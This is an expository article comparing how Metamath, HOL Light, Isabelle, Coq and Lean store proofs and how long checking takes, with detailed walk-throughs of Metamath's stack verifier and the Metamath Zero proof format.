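# Proof size and checking speed in Metamath, HOL Light, Isabelle, Coq and Lean

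## What is stored, what is checked and what is timed

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a formal language and checking it. The user states definitions and theorems and supplies proofs, and the program accepts a theorem only if every step of the proof follows the rules of its logic. Mathematicians use proof assistants for arguments too long for referees to check with confidence, and engineers use them to prove that compilers and operating systems meet their specifications. Metamath, HOL Light, Isabelle, Coq (renamed Rocq in 2025) and Lean are five well-known proof assistants, each with its own library of proved theorems. Metamath's largest library, set.mm, held over 40,000 proofs in February 2023 (Carneiro 2023, *Metamath and Metamath Zero*). Lean's main library is Mathlib.

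Once a theorem is proved, some of the five systems keep a record of the whole proof, while others keep only the theorem. The choice affects how much space a library takes and how long it takes to recheck. People need to recheck proofs whenever the library or the software changes, or when a proof comes from a source they have no reason to trust, such as an AI system. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, along with code written to exploit bugs in the system. A gate is a checker that allows an AI system's output to be used only if it comes with a valid proof. The time and storage a gate needs depend on what the proof system keeps.

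### Script, object and kernel

Take the theorem "P implies P", where P is any statement. Two rules of natural deduction, the style of logic that Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, set out, are enough to prove it. The start rule allows anyone to derive a statement that is already among the assumptions. Implication introduction allows anyone who has derived B with the help of an assumption A to drop that assumption and conclude "A implies B". With P in both places, the proof has two lines:

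1. P ⊢ P (start rule)
2. ⊢ P → P (implication introduction, from line 1)

The sign ⊢ has the assumptions on its left and the statement that follows from them on its right.

These two lines are a proof object, a complete record of a proof that a program can check without searching. Users of Isabelle, Coq and Lean call it a proof term. The kernel is the part of a proof system that must be correct to keep the system from accepting false statements. For this logic, it needs one small test per rule. On line 1, it checks that the statement on the right is among the assumptions on the left. On line 2, it checks that the arrow joins the dropped assumption to the conclusion of line 1. Changing line 1 to P ⊢ Q makes the first test fail, because Q is not among the assumptions.

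Most people write a proof script instead of writing such records by hand. The script is a list of instructions that the system must run to find or rebuild the proof. For "P implies P", the script might amount to "assume the left side, then look for the goal among the assumptions", or simply "try the automatic prover". Each instruction calls a tactic, a program that constructs proof steps. A tactic may try ten rules that fail before it finds the two that work. The proof object contains only those two, but running the script again repeats the whole search.

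The length of a script is a poor guide to the size of the proof it produces. "P implies P" is too small to show how much the two can differ, but *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) gives a slightly larger example, the theorem that appending the empty list to any list gives back the same list. The Coq script is a single line with six tactic calls. Running it produces a proof term that contains the induction principle for lists, the property under induction, the base case, and the inductive step with its rewriting. Isabelle's standard library proves the same theorem with two instructions, one for induction and one for general automation.

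### Keeping the proof or keeping the theorem

The first design goes back to Automath, which N. G. de Bruijn built around 1970 and in which statements and proofs were expressions of one formal language. De Bruijn wanted the proof checker to be, as *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) puts it, "something short enough to be checked by hand". This became the de Bruijn criterion: a small independent program, sharing no code with the system's own kernel, should be able to check the system's proofs. Although a proof may run to megabytes, sceptics can write their own checker and then have to trust only that program and the logic. Metamath, Coq and Lean all store what such a checker needs, although for Coq and Lean it must redo some computation.

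In 1972, Robin Milner's first system, Stanford LCF, ran on a machine that could address little more than 1 MB of memory, which dozens of researchers shared. Proof objects easily filled it (Paulson 2022, *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*). In the successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner kept the theorems but discarded their proofs.

In the LCF design, the type system of the programming language prevents a faulty program from producing a false theorem. The kernel defines a data type called "theorem" and hides how its values are built. Code outside the kernel can obtain these values only by calling the kernel's functions, one for each axiom or rule. To prove "P implies P", a program calls the start-rule function on P and receives the theorem P ⊢ P. It then passes that theorem to the function for implication introduction and receives ⊢ P → P. The computer can now reuse the memory that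 held the first theorem, and no record of the two calls remains.

Tactics fit into this design through a pair of types, which Ringer and colleagues write as follows:

- tactic = goal → (goal list × proof)
- proof = theorem list → theorem

A tactic takes a goal and returns simpler goals, together with a function that turns theorems for those goals into a theorem for the original one. Given the goal P → P, a first tactic returns the goal "P, assuming P" and a function that applies implication introduction. A second tactic closes the remaining goal with the start rule. When no goals are left, the system runs the functions in reverse order. Each function must go through the kernel, so a badly written tactic can fail or run for ever, but it cannot produce a false theorem. Users can therefore search for proofs in any way they like, and *Extensibility and LCF* presents this freedom as the point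 of the design. HOL Light and Isabelle both follow this design, though Isabelle can record proof terms on request.

Writers disagree on whether LCF systems meet the de Bruijn criterion. Ringer and colleagues say that HOL Light and Isabelle do, since every inference passes through a small kernel. Paulson, who developed Isabelle, calls the LCF design an alternative to the criterion, because the system produces no certificate and a sceptic has to trust the kernel that ran. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) likewise lists HOL and Isabelle as having a kernel but no proof objects. Paulson's usage is more helpful for discussing proof size and checking speed, because a second party without a proof object has to rerun the scripts in the original system.

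Paulson (2025), in *Why don't you use dependent types?*, calls proof objects "completely unnecessary and a huge waste of space" because type checking in the implementation language already excludes illegitimate steps. This is a good answer to worries about buggy tactics, but a weaker one for someone who distrusts the kernel itself or has received the proof from a stranger. The Lean Language Reference warns that Lean's tactics can perform arbitrary actions when they run, so building a hostile library can compromise the user's computer. With a proof object in a plain format, the recipient need not run any of the sender's code. *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) calls the criterion only a first step toward safety, since somebody still has to establish that the kernel is correct.

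### What a checking time can measure

"How long does the library take to check?" can refer to at least three different jobs, and Lean has tools for all of them.

- **Replay** means running the proof scripts again from the start, searches included. Lean's build command does this, and passes each finished proof to the kernel.
- **Re-checking stored objects** skips the tactics. A tool called lean4checker reads the proofs that an earlier build saved in files with the ending .olean and sends them through Lean's kernel again. It catches code that slipped a theorem past the kernel, though an error in the kernel itself would survive, and the tool assumes that the files are well formed.
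- **Checking an export** involves an outside program. An export is a file with a library's statements and proof objects in a form that such a program can read. Lean's comparator tool, made for hostile proofs, builds the proof inside a sandbox, exports it, and checks the export outside the sandbox with Lean's kernel, an independent checker or both.

The checking time reported for a library depends on whether it covers the whole build or only the kernel, and on whether it is elapsed time or single-core time. Ullrich (2024), in *Are We Fast Yet*, reports that a complete build of Mathlib in January 2024 took about 21 minutes on a Ryzen 9 processor with 32 threads, and about 5 hours of single-core time. In his breakdown of build time, the largest share, 45%, goes to typeclass inference, the search for facts such as "the real numbers form a field" that a proof uses without mentioning. The kernel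 accounts for about 4%. If that share applies to the 5-hour figure, the kernel ran for about 12 minutes.

HOL Light keeps no proofs, so replay is normally the only option. Metamath's set.mm contains proofs and no scripts, so a checker just reads the file from beginning to end. Carneiro gives 8 seconds for this with the classic verifier metamath.exe and 0.9 seconds with an optimised one, and calls it massively faster than checking proofs in the other four systems. His slide doesn't include the machine he used or times for the other systems. The 8 seconds is about 2,000 times faster than Ullrich's 5 hours for Lean, and about 90 times faster than the 12 minutes of kernel work. Both factors are rough, because the machines and libraries differ. Metamath is much faster in either comparison, but most of the larger factor comes from work that Lean does before its kernel checks a proof.

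### What a size can measure

People write and maintain script source, which is measured in lines or bytes. Compressed source gives a fairer comparison between two languages, because compression removes much of the effect of indentation, long names and stock phrases. Neither figure includes the steps that tactics fill in. The developers who benchmark Mathlib therefore record lines of source and bytes of .olean files separately, as a message in the Zulip Chat Archive shows.

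The size of stored objects depends heavily on the encoding. One factor is sharing, which means storing a repeated expression once and referring back to it. Another is how the system loads its files. When Mathlib moved from Lean 3 to Lean 4, its files on disk grew from 436 MB to 3.1 GB, but the time to import the library fell from 10.6 to 1.5 seconds, according to Ullrich. The new files already have the layout they need in memory, so they load with almost no conversion. For download, a compression tool shrinks the 3.1 GB to 200 MB without changing the proofs.

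Exported text is larger still. Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark of proof checkers for Lean, has a test page, *Test "mathlib"*, for an export of the complete library. The export was made with Lean 4.36.0, takes up 5.9 GB and has 112.1 million lines. The memory needed to check it depends more on the checker than on the proofs. Some of the listed checkers use 2.5 GB for this export, and others need 13.4 GB. An LCF system stores no proof objects by default, so the size of its stored proof objects can't be used to measure how long its proofs are.

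### How the measure can reverse a ranking

Suppose two systems, A and B, contain exactly the same theorems. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Script source | 20 MB | 60 MB |
| Exported proof objects | 6,000 MB | 900 MB |
| Replay, processor time | 40 min | 90 min |
| Replay, clock time on 16 cores | 40 min | 6 min |
| Checking the export, processor time | 12 min | 3 min |

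A has a third as much source as B and replays in less than half the time on a single core. B's exported proofs are nearly seven times smaller, and an outside program checks them four times as fast. B also replays faster on 16 cores, because its files divide evenly among them, while each file in A needs the one before it and leaves 15 cores idle. Somebody who edits the library every day would therefore have reason to prefer A on a single core and B on a large server. B would be the better choice for a system that receives finished proofs and never runs a script.

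### Confounders

Even when two people time the same job, their results can differ for other reasons, most obviously hardware. To correct for hardware, Lean Kernel Arena counts the instructions that a checker executes and converts them to time at a fixed rate of 6.0 billion per second. The resulting "virtual" processor time can be compared across machines, but it doesn't reflect the time a checker saves by using several cores at once. It also depends on the rate chosen, which is a convention. Lean's official checker takes 33.7 minutes for the Mathlib export at the arena's rate, but the same run would come to about 25 minutes at the 8 billion instructions per second that Ullrich uses.

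The checker's version matters about as much. Version 4.35.0 of the official checker took the 33.7 minutes, in an arena round that is still in progress and whose newest dated entry is from 26 November 2026. A development build from 14 November takes 27.3 minutes on the same file, and the fastest program listed, an outside checker written in Rust called nano-lean, takes 63.0 seconds. All three checked the same proofs, so a slow time for one checker does not show that the format is slow. Lean Kernel Arena's *Rounds* cautions that results are only really comparable within a round, because the checkers, the tests, the Lean version and the machine all change between rounds.

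Whether a timing includes parsing (reading the text and turning it into data) matters most for the fastest programs. In Ullrich's breakdown, parsing took 0.2% of the build time, so leaving it out would barely change the total. But a checker that gets through 5.9 GB in 63 seconds handles about 94 MB of text per second, and reading could well be a large part of its work. A timing that starts after the file is in memory would make such a checker look faster than it is.

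Library content is the hardest confounder to remove. Carneiro puts set.mm on the same order of magnitude as Mathlib, which still allows a severalfold difference, and both libraries have changed since 2023. Counting theorems only partly corrects for this, because one library may split into twenty small lemmas what another proves in a single theorem. Such differences also affect times per theorem or per megabyte. A fairer comparison needs the same theorem in both systems, though the two proofs may still take different routes.

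## Metamath: every proof step stored

Norman Megill created Metamath and began its main library, set.mm, in September 1992. Metamath is a language for writing axioms, theorems and complete proofs in a text file, which any of several programs can check. Each proof step applies one axiom or one earlier theorem, without exception, according to the FAQ on the Metamath home page.

Metamath's language has almost no built-in logic. The arrow, the brackets and the axioms are all declared in the file, and even a number is a string of digit symbols. A checker only has to substitute expressions for variables and compare the results. Unlike some kernels, it does not unfold definitions or reduce expressions, so a proof that replaces a defined symbol with its meaning must cite the definition as a step.

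### The checking algorithm

Every axiom and theorem has a label, a list of hypotheses in a fixed order, and a conclusion. Some hypotheses give the type of a variable, such as "φ is a formula". Others are logical, such as "⊢ φ", which calls for a proof of φ. Modus ponens, the rule that derives ψ from φ and "φ implies ψ", has the label ax-mp in set.mm. Its conclusion is ⊢ ψ, and it has four hypotheses:

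1. φ is a formula
2. ψ is a formula
3. ⊢ φ
4. ⊢ (φ → ψ)

In its basic form, a proof is a list of labels. The checker reads the list once, from left to right, and keeps a stack, a pile of expressions that it changes only at the top. The rules come from Megill and Wheeler (2019), in *Metamath*, whose formal specification of the language takes about four pages. For each label, a checker can proceed as follows:

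- If the label belongs to a hypothesis of the theorem under proof, it puts that hypothesis on the stack.
- If the label belongs to an axiom or earlier theorem with *n* hypotheses, it takes the top *n* entries of the stack and lines them up with those hypotheses, the topmost entry against the last one.
- The entries opposite the type hypotheses give the substitution, meaning the expression that replaces each variable.
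- The checker makes this substitution in the logical hypotheses and compares each result with its stack entry, symbol by symbol. Any difference means rejection.
- It checks the disjoint-variable conditions, which limit what may replace certain pairs of variables.
- It removes the *n* entries and puts the conclusion on the stack, with the same substitution made in it.

After the last label, the stack must hold exactly one expression, and this must be the statement of the theorem.

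### "P implies P" on the stack

The natural deduction proof of "P implies P" took two lines because one of its rules drops an assumption. Set.mm has no such rule. It starts from axioms, and the proof needs ax-mp and two of them:

- ax-1: ⊢ (φ → (ψ → φ))
- ax-2: ⊢ ((φ → (ψ → χ)) → ((φ → ψ) → (φ → χ)))

Metamath Proof Explorer's *Theorem idALT* gives the proof in five lines, with φ where P stands here:

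1. ⊢ (P → (P → P)) (ax-1)
2. ⊢ (P → ((P → P) → P)) (ax-1)
3. ⊢ ((P → ((P → P) → P)) → ((P → (P → P)) → (P → P))) (ax-2)
4. ⊢ ((P → (P → P)) → (P → P)) (ax-mp, from lines 2 and 3)
5. ⊢ (P → P) (ax-mp, from lines 1 and 4)

The full list has 40 labels because the proof must also construct every formula it substitutes for a variable. The label wph puts "P is a formula" on the stack, and wi joins two formulas with an arrow. In the table, "formula" marks an entry that only establishes correct syntax.

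| Labels | What the checker reads | New top entry | Entries on the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | wph wph wph wi wi | formula (P → (P → P)) | 1 |
| 6–8 | wph wph wi | formula (P → P) | 2 |
| 9–11 | wph wph ax-1 | ⊢ (P → (P → P)) | 3 |
| 12–18 | wph wph wph wi wph wi wi | formula (P → ((P → P) → P)) | 4 |
| 19–27 | wph wph wph wi wi wph wph wi wi | formula ((P → (P → P)) → (P → P)) | 5 |
| 28–32 | wph wph wph wi ax-1 | ⊢ (P → ((P → P) → P)) | 6 |
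| 33–38 | wph wph wph wi wph ax-2 | line 3 of the proof | 7 |
| 39 | ax-mp | ⊢ ((P → (P → P)) → (P → P)) | 4 |
| 40 | ax-mp | ⊢ (P → P) | 1 |

At label 32, the top two stack entries are "formula P" and "formula (P → P)". They match the two type hypotheses of ax-1, so P replaces φ and (P → P) replaces ψ. Ax-1 has no logical hypotheses to check, so the verifier puts its conclusion on the stack.

At label 39, the checker has to compare formulas. Ax-mp takes four entries. The lower two are the formulas (P → ((P → P) → P)), which replaces φ, and ((P → (P → P)) → (P → P)), which replaces ψ. The hypothesis ⊢ φ then becomes line 2 of the proof, and ⊢ (φ → ψ) becomes line 3. These match the upper two entries exactly, so the checker removes all four entries and adds the new ψ.

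If somebody changes label 38 from ax-2 to ax-1, the checker rejects the proof. Ax-1 removes only two entries from the stack, which leaves an extra "formula P" there. When the checker then matches stack entries to the four hypotheses of ax-mp, it finds a proved statement where the second hypothesis requires a formula.

The checker doesn't need to search, because the labels determine which rule comes next and the formula entries determine the substitution. Megill and Wheeler note that requiring every variable to have a declared type can greatly simplify calculating the substitution. Storing the steps that build formulas makes the proof longer. Of the 40 labels, 35 build formulas and only five are logical steps.

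### Disjoint variables

Proofs with quantifiers need a further check. The formula ∃x x ≠ y means that something differs from a given y, which is true whenever there are at least two objects. Substituting x for y gives ∃x x ≠ x, which means something differs from itself. To block such substitutions, an axiom or theorem can declare that x and y must stay disjoint.

When a proof uses a statement with this declaration, the checker verifies that the expressions substituted for x and y share no variables. It also checks that the theorem being proved declares each variable in one expression disjoint from each variable in the other, so the restriction also applies to later proofs that use the theorem.

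The theorem ax17eq in set.mm states that x = y implies ∀z x = y, provided that z is disjoint from both x and y. Megill and Wheeler show a violation by deleting the declaration that x and z are disjoint. Verification then stops at step 29, which uses the axiom ax-c16. The axiom's variables x and y must be disjoint, and the proof replaces them with z and x. The error message gives the axiom, both replacements and the missing pair. The proof of "P implies P" uses no statement with such a condition.

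### The compressed format

Building (P → P) again each time wastes both space and checking time. Set.mm therefore keeps its proofs in a compressed format, which opens with a bracketed list of the labels used, leaving out the theorem's own hypotheses. For "P implies P" this list is wi, ax-1, ax-2, ax-mp. A string of capital letters follows:

AAABZBZFAACAFABBGFBAFCAFADEE

Here A stands for the hypothesis that P is a formula, and B to E stand for the four labels in their listed order. Z saves the expression on top of the stack. AAAB builds (P → P), which the first Z saves as F. The next B builds (P → (P → P)), which the second Z saves as G. Each later F puts (P → P) back on the stack without rebuilding it. The proof uses F five times and G once, so 26 steps and two save marks replace the 40 labels. Longer proofs need combinations of letters for some steps, and they can save proved statements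 in the same way as formulas.

Carneiro, who maintains Metamath, distinguishes compression from minimisation in a reply to O'Rear's *Yet another new proof verifier* (2016). Compression finds duplicated subproofs, and its result is essentially unique. Minimisation searches for a different, shorter proof, often using theorems added since the original. A contributor may spend a long time on minimisation, but the checker only checks the stored result.

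Citing earlier theorems saves far more than compression does. Set.mm's theorem prth states that if φ implies ψ and χ implies θ, then "φ and χ" implies "ψ and θ". Its own proof has three logical steps. Megill and Wheeler count 274 steps in total when the proofs of all the theorems it depends on are included, leaving out the construction of formulas. If every citation of a theorem were replaced by a full copy of its proof, prth would need 28,349 steps. The checker avoids this expansion by checking each theorem once and afterwards using only its hypotheses, conclusion and disjointness conditions.

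### The size of set.mm

In June 2019, set.mm was 34,554,442 bytes and contained 32,250 theorems, 2,254 axioms and definitions, and many explanatory comments. By 2026 it had over 47,000 theorems. At the 2019 average of about 1,070 bytes per theorem, comments included, the file would now be about 50 MB. That is less than a hundredth of the size of the 5.9 GB Mathlib export, although the two libraries cover different mathematics.

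### How long verification takes

In *metamath-docker and profiling checkmm.cpp*, Bartlett (2025) timed six verifiers on set.mm in October 2025. He ran each one ten times in the same Ubuntu container and averaged the results. The times cover the whole command, including loading the file. His post does not give the processor or the exact version of set.mm.

| Program | Language | Elapsed time | Processor time |
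|---|---|---|---|
| metamath-knife | Rust | 0.57 s | 0.56 s |
| mmj2 | Java | 3.1 s | 7.0 s |
| metamath.exe | C | 3.3 s | 3.3 s |
| checkmmc | C++ | 5.2 s | 5.1 s |
| checkmm | TypeScript | 6.0 s | 7.1 s |
| mmverify.py | Python | 14.9 s | 14.8 s |

The processor times are user time, which excludes work done by the operating system. Eric Schmidt wrote the original checkmm in C++ in 2010, and Bartlett later translated it into TypeScript. In the container, the command "checkmm" runs the translation and "checkmmc" runs the original. The C++ program therefore took the 5.2 seconds, which is consistent with Bartlett's announcement that he had finally made the C++ version faster than the TypeScript one.

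O'Rear's SMM3, the forerunner of metamath-knife, came close to these speeds in June 2016. On a MacBook Air with a two-core, 1.6 GHz Intel i5-5250U processor, it verified that month's set.mm in 1.01 seconds with one thread and 0.49 seconds with four. Metamath.exe took 4.8 seconds on the same laptop.

A 2026 run over more than 47,000 theorems took 6.35 seconds, but the person who reported it named neither the verifier nor the machine, so we can't tell from it whether verification has become slower or faster. Times for metamath.exe show how much the machine matters. They rose and fell while the library kept growing, from 4.8 seconds in 2016 to 2.84 seconds in the 2019 book, 8 seconds on Carneiro's 2023 slide and 3.3 seconds in Bartlett's container.

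The container also affects checking time. A month earlier, Bartlett (2025), in *checkmm.cpp*, had used a container based on Alpine Linux, which has a different C library. In that container, Metamath.exe took 3.9 seconds and mmverify.py took 19.7 seconds. Bartlett attributes most of the improvement in October to the change of container.

### Language, threads and implementation

The checkmm programs are evidence that language does not explain the ranking in the table, even though Python is the slowest and Rust the fastest. Bartlett's TypeScript translation used to run about twice as fast as the C++ original, although C++ normally produces faster programs. He traced most of the gap to how each program looks up a theorem by its label. The C++ version used ordered maps, in which lookups take longer as the library grows. The TypeScript version used JavaScript objects, which are hash tables and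 find an entry in roughly constant time. When Bartlett put hash tables into the C++ program, most of the gap closed.

A verifier written in Rust can also be slow. Bruder (2025), in *Question about verifier speed*, describes a new one that took about 30 seconds to check set.mm on a machine where metamath.exe took about five. Metamath-knife, also written in Rust, takes about a sixth as long as metamath.exe in Bartlett's table. Measured against metamath.exe, the two Rust programs differ in speed by a factor of about 35. Carneiro suspected memory management, particularly the creation of very many small strings. Bruder had already avoided most of these and never found the cause, but he reduced the time to under four seconds by dividing the work among threads.

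Multiple threads speed up checking because each proof depends only on the statements of earlier theorems, so a program can check many proofs at once. In O'Rear's tests, four threads roughly halved the time on two cores. At first they helped less, because SMM3 handled Megill's large section of set.mm as one piece at the end, leaving three threads idle while the fourth finished it. Starting with the largest pieces removed most of the delay.

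Metamath-knife leads the table while using about one core. Its processor time almost equals its elapsed time, and Bartlett saw no significant change when he limited it to one thread. It is about six times as fast as metamath.exe. By contrast, mmj2's processor time is more than twice its elapsed time. Bartlett attributed this to multithreading, but Carneiro replied that mmj2 itself checks proofs on one thread and that Java's runtime, which clears unused memory in the background, may explain the extra processor time. Although mmj2 finishes sooner than the C++ verifier checkmmc, it uses more processor time.

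At these speeds, checking proofs takes only part of the total time. In one of O'Rear's runs with four threads, SMM3 spent 86 milliseconds parsing the file, 149 checking names and working out which declarations apply where, and 222 checking the proofs. SMM3 could also recheck the library after a small edit in under 100 milliseconds, or in about 18 when set.mm was split into one file per section.

### Long proofs that people cannot read

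Storing every step makes Metamath proofs hard to read in their source form. Carneiro calls the big blocks of compressed letters off-putting for newcomers and poorly suited to source control, and says that in practice people need a tool to read a proof. The Metamath site has web pages that show the formula at every logical step, with links to each theorem used. The complete set has around 35,000 files and needs about 3.5 GB of free space, roughly a hundred times the size of the 2019 source file.

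Some proofs are also long because the checker has so few rules. Textbooks often assume φ, prove ψ, and conclude "φ implies ψ" by the Deduction Theorem. This theorem relies on an algorithm that rewrites every step of the original proof. Megill and Wheeler left the algorithm out of Metamath because it would greatly complicate the language and the verifier. Writing out the rewritten proof is also impractical, because the number of steps quickly becomes huge. Set.mm's contributors instead put the prefix "φ →" in front of the hypotheses and the conclusion from the beginning. They add an assumption by extending the prefix, using earlier theorems for the necessary steps. This keeps proofs reasonably short, but authors have to plan for it when they state a theorem.

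The Metamath community defends stored steps mainly on the grounds that "proofs stay proven". In many other systems, a change to a tactic or to the syntax can break old scripts, which someone then has to repair. A Metamath proof contains no tactic calls, so improvements to proof-writing tools cannot affect it. Because every step is stored, a reader can also follow any step without knowing how a tactic found it.

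### Automation from outside

Metamath's checker does not find proofs, so users use separate proof assistants. These include mmj2, which can fill in some steps; metamath-lamp, which runs in a web browser; and yamma, a VS Code extension. Metamath.exe also has a built-in proof assistant. As with tactics in an LCF system, a bug in one of these tools cannot get a false proof accepted.

Carneiro defends separating the writing tool from the checker by arguing that people write a proof once and check it many times. The writing tool can then be large and convenient, while the checker stays small and fast. He acknowledges that Metamath's assistants lag behind those of HOL Light, Isabelle, Coq and Lean in small-scale automation, which handles routine steps. Anyone may write a better assistant, but few people will. The checker needs no tactics because of the separation, but the tools around it still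 lack enough good ones.

The format is easier for automated provers to use. Metamath has only one kind of proof step, the application of an earlier statement, so a program can treat a proof as a tree of such applications. Developers have trained machine-learning provers such as Holophrasm and GPT-f on Metamath, and set.mm's list of contributors includes OpenAI. Carneiro remarks that verification is fast enough that the prover or the training is usually the bottleneck. He has also developed an algorithm that converts proofs from OpenTheory, an exchange format for HOL Light and related systems, into Metamath. Whatever its source, a Metamath proof must contain every step, including those that users of other systems could leave to a tactic.

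### Text instead of trees

Metamath's specification treats formulas as strings of symbols, whereas most programs that handle formulas store them as trees, in which (P → P) is an arrow with two branches. Line 3 of the proof above has 33 symbols after the ⊢ and contains (P → P) three times. The compressed format can save a whole string for reuse, but it can't share a part that occurs inside several different strings. Long formulas with many repetitions can therefore take much more space to store and much more time to compare than trees with shared branches.

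The loss seems small for set.mm as it stands. O'Rear devised an algorithm that avoids the worst cases, but found it faster than plain strings only when a single proof step reached about a million symbols. He called it "of mostly theoretical interest". Carneiro nevertheless adopted trees and fuller sharing in his redesign, Metamath Zero, which checks a translation of set.mm in 195 milliseconds.

### Definitions that are formally axioms

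Metamath uses the same kind of statement for axioms and definitions, and a verifier accepts both without proof. In set.mm, axiom labels start with "ax-" and definition labels start with "df-", but these prefixes don't affect verification. Megill and Wheeler warn that Metamath will not prevent a user from adding x ≠ x as an axiom.

A proper definition only introduces an abbreviation, such as "P or Q" for "not P implies Q". The new symbol must be removable from any formula, and the definition must not make any old formula provable that was not provable before. A statement labelled df-easy that asserted ⊢ φ with no hypotheses would let anyone prove every formula in one logical step. All six verifiers in Bartlett's table would still accept the file, because every proof in it would follow from the stated axioms.

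Megill and Wheeler justify the design partly by citing the logician Stanisław Leśniewski, who regarded definitions as statements of the system on the same footing as axioms. The design also keeps the language small by leaving out rules for acceptable definitions, which can be subtle. Set.mm's contributors made almost all their definitions directly eliminable, and mmj2's definitionCheck command tests whether they are sound. The recommended settings exempt the axioms and four definitions that must be justified separately: the one for "if and only if" and three basic ones for classes, the collections of set theory. Bartlett's mmj2 command loaded the file and verified the proofs without calling definitionCheck, so none of his timings includes this check.

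A gate therefore needs to check more than whether a file is accepted. A safer gate would fix the axioms and definitions in advance and reject any submission that adds to them, or run a definition check on each addition. Metamath.exe can also list the axioms and definitions that a given theorem depends on. The list for prth contains four axioms, including ax-mp, and the definitions of "if and only if" and "and".

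An author can write a question mark in place of a missing proof step. The specification permits a verifier to skip such an unfinished proof if it warns the user, so an automated system that accepts or rejects proofs has to treat the warning as a rejection.

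## Metamath Zero: a proof format built for fast checking

Carneiro started Metamath Zero, or MM0, in 2019. He kept Metamath's practice of storing every proof step, but redesigned the proof file to leave the checker as little work as possible. He also wanted a verifier small enough for someone to prove correct, down to its machine code. Speed matters because a verifier can't save and reuse its results, as a proof-writing tool can, unless its users also trust the program that saves them (Carneiro 2019, *Metamath Zero*).

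### A statement file and a proof file

A Metamath file mixes axioms, definitions, statements and proofs. MM0 divides them between two files. The first, with the ending .mm0, is readable text that contains the axioms, the definitions and the theorems to prove, but no proofs. "P implies P" takes one line there:

theorem id (P: wff): $ P -> P $;

Here "wff" means that P is a formula, and the dollar signs enclose the mathematics. The second file, the .mmb file, contains the proofs in binary form. The verifier reads both files and reports whether the second proves everything stated in the first. A person has to read the .mm0 file, because no program can tell whether a statement means what its author intended. The .mmb file can go unread and untrusted, so the format also works for proofs from strangers.

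The conference version of the paper, Carneiro's *Metamath Zero* (2020), uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The statement needs only natural numbers and exponentiation, while the proof needs modular forms and much else. An MM0 proof file may add definitions and theorems but no axioms, so the definition of a modular form can go there and the statement file can be short. Metamath can't allow new definitions while banning new axioms, because a ban on axioms there would also ban definitions. In his 2022 dissertation, also titled *Metamath Zero*, Carneiro estimates that leaving the theorems out of set.mm would remove 99.27% of its formal content.

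### The logic

Every expression in MM0 has a sort, such as "formula" or "natural number". Some variables are names, which a quantifier can bind, and others stand for whole expressions. A variable of the second type comes with a list of the names that its replacement may contain, whereas Metamath lists the pairs of variables that must stay disjoint. A proof can use three rules:

- It can cite a hypothesis of the theorem.
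- It can apply an axiom or earlier theorem, with expressions substituted for the variables.
- It can replace a statement with one that differs only in the unfolding of definitions.

Metamath has only the first two. The third lets MM0 treat a definition as an abbreviation with a body, which the verifier checks. Such a definition contains no assertion, so a false axiom can't enter the file labelled as a definition, the way df-easy could in Metamath. Coq and Lean also unfold definitions, but their kernels compute where to do so, whereas an MM0 proof has to list each unfolding.

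MM0 stores expressions as trees, which also ensures that each has only one reading, whereas a Metamath string can have more than one. Suppose someone declares the arrow without brackets, and let F be a false statement. Axiom ax-1 gives F → ((F → F) → F), which the file stores as F → F → F → F. Metamath's checker compares only strings, so a later step can read this string as (F → (F → F)) → F. Ax-1 also gives F → (F → F), and modus ponens then proves F. Set.mm is safe because its brackets allow only one reading of each formula, but Metamath verifiers don't check for ambiguity.

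### A proof as a list of instructions

The proof file contains instructions for a simple machine with a stack, like the one in Metamath, and a heap, which is a numbered list of saved items. These instructions do most of the work:

- **Ref** *i* puts heap item *i* on the stack.
- **Term** *f* takes the arguments of the symbol *f* from the stack and replaces them with the finished expression.
- **Save** adds the top stack entry to the heap and leaves it on the stack.
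- **Hyp** takes a hypothesis from the stack and adds it to the heap as a proved statement.
- **Thm** *T* applies the axiom or theorem *T*. It takes the intended conclusion and the substituted expressions from the stack, then runs the Unify list for *T*.

Metamath Zero stores a short list of instructions, called Unify, once with each theorem. These instructions take an expression apart and compare its pieces with the theorem's statement.

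Carneiro's dissertation works through a small theorem called a1i, which derives b → a from a proof of a. The proof takes a → (b → a) from an axiom, a1, and applies modus ponens, mp. At the start, heap item 0 is a and item 1 is b. The arrow is named im. The 16 instructions below follow the order set by his rule for Thm. His printed listing has them in a slightly different order.

| Instructions | Purpose | Stack afterwards |
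|---|---|---|
| Ref 0, Hyp | save ⊢ a as heap item 2 | empty |
| Ref 0, Ref 1 | give the substitution for a1 | a; b |
| Ref 0, Ref 1, Ref 0, Term im | build b → a | a; b; a; b → a |
| Save | save b → a as heap item 3 | a; b; a; b → a |
| Term im | build a → (b → a) | a; b; a → (b → a) |
| Thm a1 | prove it | ⊢ a → (b → a) |
| Ref 2 | fetch the hypothesis | ⊢ a → (b → a); ⊢ a |
| Ref 0, Ref 3, Ref 3 | give the substitution for mp and its conclusion | ⊢ a → (b → a); ⊢ a; a; b → a; b → a |
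| Thm mp | prove the conclusion | ⊢ b → a |

In the last row, a replaces the φ of modus ponens and b → a replaces its ψ. Following the Unify list for mp, the verifier first compares the intended conclusion with ψ. It then takes ⊢ a from the stack and compares it with φ. Finally, it takes ⊢ a → (b → a), splits it at the outer arrow, and compares the two halves with φ and ψ, making four comparisons in total.

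### Comparing addresses instead of formulas

The proof builds b → a once, and Ref 3 then supplies only its address in memory. The verifier compares two addresses to check that the right half of a → (b → a) is the expression substituted for ψ. This takes the same short time however long b → a is, unlike Metamath's symbol-by-symbol comparison.

The method relies on the program that wrote the file to build each expression only once. If it had built b → a twice, the two copies would have different addresses, and the verifier would reject a correct proof. The verifier never treats different expressions as equal, because an address always leads to the same expression. It can leave the search for duplicates to that program without the risk of accepting a false theorem.

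When the verifier builds an expression, it also records which names occur in it. It can then check substitutions using this record, which is typically 8 bytes long, instead of rereading the expression. An earlier version of the format stored these records in the proof file. Carneiro removed them because a larger file takes longer to read, which can cancel the time saved by storing them.

### The running-time bound

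For each Thm instruction, the verifier goes through the statement of the theorem that the instruction applies. Checking a proof of length *n* therefore takes O(*mn*) time, where *m* is the length of the longest theorem statement. Most statements are short, so in practice the time is roughly proportional to the length of the proof.

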